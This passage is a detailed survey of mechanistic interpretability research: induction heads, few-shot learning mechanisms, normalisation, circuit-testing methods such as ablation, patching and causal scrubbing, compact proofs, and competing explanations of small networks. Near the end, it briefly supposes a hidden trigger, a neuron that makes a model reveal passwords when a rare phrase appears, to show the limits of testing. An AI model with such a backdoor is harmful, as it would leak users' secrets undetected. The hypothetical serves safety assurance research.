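$$t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$$

Elhage and colleagues write this as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_1} \otimes W$. The first factor leaves the query's token where it is, the second shifts the key's token by one position, and $W$ compares the two. For an induction head, $W$ should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. In the table above, $W$ is 6 times the identity matrix.

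Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. First, they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although the model had not learned which random tokens tend to follow which. Second, they calculated the eigenvalue score described earlier for both $W$ and the OV table. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both, so they match identical tokens and copy what they attend to.

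The researchers had noticed these heads by their strong K-composition, but the second check isn't circular, because strong composition doesn't have to produce a match. If $W$ were −6 times the identity, the composition would be just as strong, but the head would put little attention on the matching position.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a more quantitative test in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Redwood trained its own two-layer models and replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing that head. For the induction head, attending only to the start marker and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Redwood's induction heads also matched pairs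 of tokens, and adding that rule recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore captures almost all of what the previous-token head contributes, but leaves out about a third of what the induction head contributes. Chan and colleagues later characterised induction heads more rigorously with causal scrubbing, which the next section explains.

### The faulty diagram

The original analysis also contained a mistake. To measure composition as described earlier, Elhage and colleagues needed the norm (called the Frobenius norm) of a product of four matrices:

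$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O W_V \rVert_F$$

The first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. Products of this kind are large, so the team had written a library that rearranges them to save computation. For eigenvalues this is legitimate, since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero ones. The library applied the same rule to the norm, moving a matrix from one end of the product to the other, but there the rule is false:

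$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of both products are zero, but the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0.

The wrong formula accidentally measured something closely related to induction. It compared the part of the stream that the later head's query reads with the part that the earlier head writes to. These parts coincide for an induction head and its previous-token head, so that pair stood out and other kinds of composition disappeared from the diagram. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah writes in the correction that the model contains more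 composition than it had seemed to.

The team's two checks could not have revealed this because they tested only whether the heads match and copy, which they do. An exact account can therefore pass good tests and still be incomplete. But the claim about composition was a number with a stated formula, so recalculating it from the same weights was enough to correct it. The informal description "this head looks for repeated text" needed no correction because it included no claim about which heads compose.

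### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads also explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 models, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Reading circuits from the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so the researchers defined induction heads by their behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. Every model with more than one layer developed induction heads. In the largest models, most were in the first half of the layers, but in small models without MLP layers they were in the last layer.

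A head that behaves like an induction head may use a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends there. This circuit uses Q-composition instead of K-composition. Models that keep positions out of the residual stream, including those with rotary positions, can't use this mechanism.

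The induction heads formed abruptly, usually after the model had seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) that this coincidence is widely cited as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly. But many things change at once during training, so the two changes could coincide without one causing the other.

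The causal evidence came from small models. In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely show, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

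They also removed single heads from trained models with one to six layers. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They didn't run this experiment on the large models, for which the cost would have been much higher. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect the difference:

| Claim | Small, without MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
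| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues gave examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the right words when the text repeated a sentence in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one. These heads show that induction can extend to similar items as well as identical ones, but a few chosen heads can't establish how much of in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues also noted that large models could contain other kinds of composition, which might form in the same period and contribute more to in-context learning.

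One of their results should have raised doubts about the in-context learning score. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter model. The large model was better at every position in the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins.

### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", a model should answer "dry". Simple copying can't produce this answer because "dry" isn't in the prompt.

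Todd and colleagues proposed a mechanism for such tasks in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the same task. Adding the resulting "function vector" to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. In GPT-J, the most influential heads attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

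In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

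In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

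The result was different under the earlier measure, which is the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore more about what counts as in-context learning than about what induction heads do. The 2022 study also covered much larger models than the one- to three-layer ones Yin and Steinhardt attribute to it, though its evidence for the larger models was weaker.

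Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the earlier measure no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues, however, had found their clearest effects in small models. The studies used different models and removed heads in different ways, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

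In saved checkpoints of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention patterns become more varied. But that would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

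### The same head in a different circuit

A head's role can also change during training in a small model. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models without MLP layers to label handwritten characters. Each input had two labelled images and a third image to label, which always showed the same character as one of the other two. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from the input or remember it.

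They swapped the labels to test whether the model copied them from the input or used the ones stored in its weights. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the input now shows X with 25 and Y with 24. For X, a model that copies outputs 25, and one that uses the stored label outputs 24. The models first learned to copy. Later they switched to a mixed strategy, in which they output the stored label only if it appeared somewhere in the input.

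The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch. Putting their final weights into earlier checkpoints left the models' behavior the same, except at the very start of training. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous token, which induction requires, to attending to the current token. The "induction heads" in the second layer were still there, but they had become part of a different computation.

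The two strategies also helped each other. Models learned very slowly from data that only copying could solve, but quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the mixed strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They also stopped the switch by making the third image identical to one of the first two. This worked in 12-layer models with MLP layers too, though they didn't trace the circuits in those models.

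Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found nearly the reverse, with the same first-layer attention serving two different second layers. They trained two-layer models with MLP layers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict such a sequence well in two ways:

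- It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence. If state 3 has occurred four times and state 7 followed it three times, the model gives state 7 a probability of about 0.75 after the next 3. An induction head does this by averaging over everything that followed the present state.
- It can recognise which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised probabilities. This works with shorter sequences but fails on new chains.

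For the second method, the models used what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It attends broadly to the whole sequence and averages a vector for each pair of neighbouring states:

$$c = \frac{v(s_0, s_1) + v(s_1, s_2) + \dots + v(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

Here $v$ is the vector for a pair. An MLP layer then combines $c$ with the current state, $s_n$, to make the prediction. When the researchers took this average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing another's, the model predicted according to the first chain. Both methods need a first layer that attends to the previous state.

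Which circuit formed depended on the number of chains in the training data. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them and never developed an induction head. Above that threshold, an induction head formed abruptly, but it should eventually give way to memorisation if there are no more than about 7,000 chains, a figure the researchers extrapolated. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the model the identity of the current chain raised it tenfold.

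These are toy tasks, and even the exact results about them depend on the set-up. For a simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues derived that the time until an induction head forms grows as $N / \log N$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived that the time grows as $N^2$ for a different task and a different modified architecture. If the length doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the time increases by a factor of about 1.8 under the first formula and 4 under the second. Both results can be correct, but we can't infer from either what to expect from a language model.

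The usual description of what an induction head computes is also incomplete. D'Angelo, Yuksel and colleagues write in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) that a precise characterisation "remains elusive". In models trained on Markov chains whose next state depends on several earlier ones, they identify two mechanisms that smooth the model's estimates of the next state. An account based only on counting what followed earlier matches omits both mechanisms.

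### The missing normalisation step

Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their equations, although their models used it. The difficulty is the division by $s$, the standard deviation of the whole stream vector. Suppose two routes add $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ to an otherwise empty stream. The mean is zero, so only the division matters:

| Routes present | $s$ | Normalised vector |
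|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| First only | 0.707 | (1.414, −1.414, 0, 0) |

Removing the second route changes the first two entries, although that route never wrote to them. The result for both routes is therefore not the sum of the results for each.

In an induction head, this division affects the match because the stream vectors at both positions are normalised before the head compares them. If other components double $s$ at position 3 in the first example, without otherwise affecting the match, the score falls from 6 to 3 and the weight from 0.990 to 0.834. The matrix $W$ shows which tokens match, but how strongly they match also depends on everything else in the stream.

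Sometimes one can fold the whole normalisation step into the weights. Elhage and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a related method that uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it becomes an ordinary linear map. They could also fold in the first normalisation step of their own models by normalising every column of the embedding matrix in advance, because that step's input is always a token's embedding. This doesn't work as neatly for GPT-2, where the first step's input also includes a position vector.

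The alternative for the remaining steps is to change the model. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) gradually removed normalisation from GPT-2 Small while training it further on 500 million tokens, a fraction of its original training data. Baroni and colleagues then did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, with the small losses in accuracy reported earlier. The amount of extra training data grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so they think the method could work for larger models. Normalisation makes transformers easier to train, but these experiments suggest that a trained GPT-2 model can do almost as well without it.

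Normalisation does have some function in the original models, however. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain a prediction is, largely through the division by $s$. In the example above, suppose $W_U$ turns the first two entries into the logits of two tokens and ignores the other two. The second route then affects the logits only by increasing $s$, which lowers the first token's logit from 1.414 to 1 and raises the second's from −1.414 to −1. The first token's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.88. With a fixed $s$, the second route would have no effect on the prediction. Baroni and colleagues found that the confidence neurons are inactive in the models without normalisation, so someone who studied only those models would miss this part of how GPT-2 works.

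## How can an account be tested, and is there only one?

The two studies of in-context learning described above removed attention heads in different ways, which may be one reason their conclusions differed. The simplest test of an explanation is to remove part of the model and measure how much worse it performs, and the strictest is mathematical proof. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that is a good example for comparing the tests.

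### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences, and that name's logit is 3.56 higher than the other's on average. A simple rule is enough for this: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues think that 26 of the model's 144 heads implement this rule, in three main steps:

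1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Some induction heads pass on the same information.
2. At the last token, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information. It changes the queries of later heads so that they avoid the first "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

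Two other heads do the reverse of the name movers and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

### Ablation

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with something uninformative. The simplest choice is zero, but later layers may rely on the output's usual value, so zeros can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with three different names. The average still contains the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

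Ablation can refute the claim that a set of heads is enough for a task. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference, so the circuit passed this test.

However, ablation can make important heads look useless. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that these backup heads exist because parts of GPT-2 were randomly switched off during training.

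Redundancy also makes the 87% less impressive. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough. The first circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only this circuit leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$, removing $K$ should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model $M$:

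$$\big| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \big| \approx 0$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. In the example with two circuits, removing the first leaves nothing of $C$, while $M$ still works, so the explanation fails.

The indirect-object circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst sets to remove, they found differences between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers unexplained, although ablating all of them after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

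### Patching and scrubbing

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another chosen input, so the experimenter controls what changes. Wang and colleagues used it to test what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Patching in these heads' outputs from inputs with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore pass on where the name first occurred, and hardly anything about which name it was. Ablation couldn't have shown this, because it removes both kinds of information.

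Patching can find only the parts of the model that respond differently to the two inputs. If both sentences should continue with a name, the experiment can't find the parts that determine that the next word should be a name.

If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

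Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The explanation must state which facts about the input each part of the model depends on. If it is right, replacing a part's activation with its value on any other input that shares those facts should not hurt the model's performance. For example, the duplicate-token heads' output could come from any sentence with the first mention in the same place, and the output of heads outside the circuit could come from any sentence at all. A large drop in performance refutes the explanation.

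A good score can mislead if the explanation is vague. The explanation "Every head depends on the entire input" allows a text to be swapped only with itself, so it always gets a perfect score. The full test also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every route through the model separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is also a problem for path expansion.

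### The score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit and changed one detail of the method at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
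| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its connections and token positions, so ablating connections at specific positions tests their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

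The score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the circuit's is divided by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. But the percentages for the individual sentences are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on individual sentences.

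Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting outputs to zero also destroys the information that a name comes next, so a circuit must then include whatever produces that information. Replacing outputs with their averages preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity even in a model compiled by Tracr, where the known mechanism should settle which search methods work. The model computes the fraction of tokens that are "x", and one of its connections supplies an attention head with token positions. Setting these positions to zero breaks the model, so the connection seems essential. But swapping them between texts changes nothing, because they are the same for every text, and by that test the connection seems unnecessary. Earlier researchers had counted it as part of the correct circuit,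 but they evaluated three automatic methods that rely on swapping, so the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that fits swapping, which omits the connection, all three methods found that circuit perfectly.

A compiled model can show that a search method is unreliable, but success there doesn't guarantee success on trained models.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

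All the tests so far use a sample of inputs. A proof covers every input, and for a small enough model one can always prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to avoid most of this work. They write a program $B$ that calculates a number from a model's weights, and prove that for every model $M$ of a given design,

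$$B(M) \le \text{average accuracy of } M$$

They judge an explanation by how high this lower bound is and how much calculation it takes. A wrong explanation produces a low bound rather than a false guarantee, because the inequality holds for every model.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the number, so each number gets about 3.44 times as much weight as the next one down. Full attention to a number raises its own logit about 21.7 above the others on average. For the input 43, 47, 46, 41, these averages give:

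| Number | Weight relative to 47 | Attention | Added to its own logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 47 | 1 | 0.770 | 16.7 |
| 46 | 0.291 | 0.224 | 4.9 |
| 41 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The model should answer 47 by a wide margin. For the input 47, 46, 46, 46, however, the three smaller numbers together get 0.466 of the attention, and the score for 47 is only 11.6, against 10.1 for 46. The direct path from the last token also affects the logits, by about 2.5 in either direction. A proof that has to assume the least favourable effects can't guarantee the right answer here, even if the model gives it.

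Running the model on every input means checking $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, sequences. A shorter proof is possible because attention takes an average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't make the output worse than repeating the worst of them would, so the proof only needs to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. That leaves about 87,000 combinations, not counting differences in how often each number repeats.

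Still shorter proofs use the finding that the attention score depends almost entirely on the number attended to. In the table of attention scores, the component that represents this pattern is about 620 times as large as the next one. These are the results for some of the 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
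| Bound parts of the model separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications with cruder error bounds | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs give much lower bounds, but they also show that faithfulness matters, because among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher for models whose attention scores fitted the simple pattern more closely.

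The proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation. Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to check the copying step. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

### Errors without a pattern

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. The attention scores are a product of several matrices, and simplifying each matrix leaves out a small remainder with no recognisable pattern. In the real model these remainders barely affect the result, but unless we can explain why, we have to assume in the proof that they combine in the worst possible way.

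If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. If four such sums are multiplied together, the worst case is 10,000 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. They suggest researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error bound at layer $\ell$, then

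$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + r_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most the layer can stretch a difference and $r_\ell$ is the new error at that layer. If every layer triples differences and adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 4 after four and about 26,600 after twelve.

In a language model with 33 million parameters, this method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron. When the researchers used only the strongest feature at each neuron, the crosscoder kept 63% of its performance in the tested layer if it had been trained with a penalty for such overlaps, compared with 10% without the penalty. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a more detailed explanation of small models gave a better bound for a proof of the same length.

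Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a more limited guarantee. For a region $\mathcal{H}$ of stream vectors around a sentence, they certify how far a transcoder can be from the MLP layer it replaces:

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \text{Transcoder}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

They do the same for sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, the certified errors were substantial and grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found growing errors, so the problem isn't just loose bounds.

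They also replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either list. In the worst layer, overlap fell to 0.27 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder but only to 0.70 for its transcoder, so how much the features change depends heavily on the method. GPT-2's prediction also changed for 21% of these substitutions, so some features should have changed. Retraining the autoencoder cut the certified error by about 90%, but Ladner and Althoff could still guarantee only that at least two or three of the 20 features would remain after a rewording.

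These certificates cover one layer at a time and bound only the difference in outputs, so they don't answer the earlier objection that a transcoder may compute its outputs by a different method from the model's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for circuits instead, though in vision models.

### Different models, different methods

Even a complete account of GPT-2's circuit would not show how other models choose between two names. Adhikari's one-layer model does a simplified version of the task with two heads. A two-layer model with one head per layer also succeeds, but its second head depends on the first one's output. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but comparing the small models with GPT-2 can't establish it, because GPT-2 handled 15 sentence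 templates in ordinary English, whereas the small models saw one fixed template with six names. Their training also covered all 60 possible sequences, so their perfect score doesn't show that they learned a general rule.

Addition modulo a number, where totals wrap around as on a clock, is a better comparison because the task stays exactly the same. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer does it by adding angles on circles, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar models to add modulo 59 and found a second method in models whose attention was fixed and uniform. Both are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2:

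- **Clock:** 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.
- **Pizza:** The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction 210°. Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints at either 210° or 30°, and doubling either angle gives 60°.

The clock method has to multiply the two inputs, while the pizza method only has to average them and then use an MLP layer to double the angle. The disadvantage is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both end up there, although their sums are different. For a candidate answer $c$ and a circle of frequency $k$, with $w = 2\pi k / 59$, the logits are

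$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.866 for 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, and 0 for 1 and 7. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a model with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. The model uses several circles, which compensates for pairs where the factor is small. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

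Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used the compact-proof approach to work out how the MLP layer doubles the angle. With $s = k(a+b)/2$, where $k$ now includes the factor $2\pi/59$, the layer approximates

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(s + \phi)\big) \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3} \cos\big(k(a + b - c)\big)$$

Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. This let Yip and colleagues prove a meaningful bound on the layer's error without trying every input. They also found that pizza models use extra circles with twice the frequency to correct the weak pairs, which makes their final logits closer to those of the clock method.

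Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock method doesn't occur naturally. They find that in one clock model and one pizza model released by Zhong and colleagues, the inputs to a group of MLP neurons with the same frequency form a flat disc, as expected if the model adds the two points. They also prove that the clock's representation can't occur at this stage if the neurons have a certain simple form, and their experiments support this assumption.

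*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method in both kinds of model, but describes it more abstractly. A circle with frequency 15 favours numbers about 3.9 (59/15) apart, and combining several such patterns leaves one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

These results undermine the claim that the two models add in fundamentally different ways. But the pizza model's logits depend much more on the distance between $a$ and $b$ than the clock model's do, and a full account has to explain that difference. Whether the models use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

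### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a single network has only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network isn't a transformer, but it is small enough to check every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that, when changed, behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

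It is easy to see how one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Neuron | 1 if above 0.5 | 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the first cutoff the neuron computes OR, and with the second it computes AND. Later neurons can use either reading.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model that learns many tasks might have fewer interpretations per task, but nobody has shown this.

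One reply is to set stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues don't think choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because they see no reason to reject an explanation just for needing one more neuron. They suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions instead of a single score. Another option is compact proofs, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. But two explanations could still give equally good bounds with proofs of the same length.

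The other reply is to accept several explanations if they all help us predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The reply is reasonable when one description can be translated into the other, but less convincing for two circuits that use different neurons, because they imply different answers about which neurons the network needs.

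Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible, though, because a network can contain several working circuits at once, as in the example with two identical circuits. A complete explanation would then include all of them. Some of the ambiguity about logic gates comes from requiring every neuron to be either 0 or 1. Saying that the neuron in the table adds its inputs is more exact and avoids the choice between AND and OR.

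## How much precision is worth its cost?

Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit because their network had only six hidden neurons. Nobody can do that for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so researchers have to choose how complete an account to aim for. Even those who accept the same equations disagree about this. Some want to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, while others would settle for partial accounts that solve a particular problem. Since 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards partial accounts.

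### The case for a complete account

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that understanding models' mechanisms will give greater assurance about how they will behave. Tests alone give limited assurance. Suppose a model passes 1,000 random tests without doing anything harmful. At the usual 95% confidence level, this only rules out rates of harm above about 0.3%, since

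$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

A service that answers a million requests a day could still do harm in up to 3,000 of them. This limit assumes that the requests resemble the tests. If one neuron makes the model reveal passwords whenever a certain rare phrase appears, tests without the phrase will never expose that behavior, but a complete account of the model would include the neuron.

Knowing a model's mechanism can also help researchers predict its failures. Gao and colleagues knew that their sparse model averaged its bracket signal over the whole text, so they could predict that it would fail on long lists. They could not have predicted this from its good results on short lists.

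However, an account that covers 99% of a model might leave out the password neuron, so the argument gives little guidance on what to do if a complete account isn't feasible.

### Are networks already clean?

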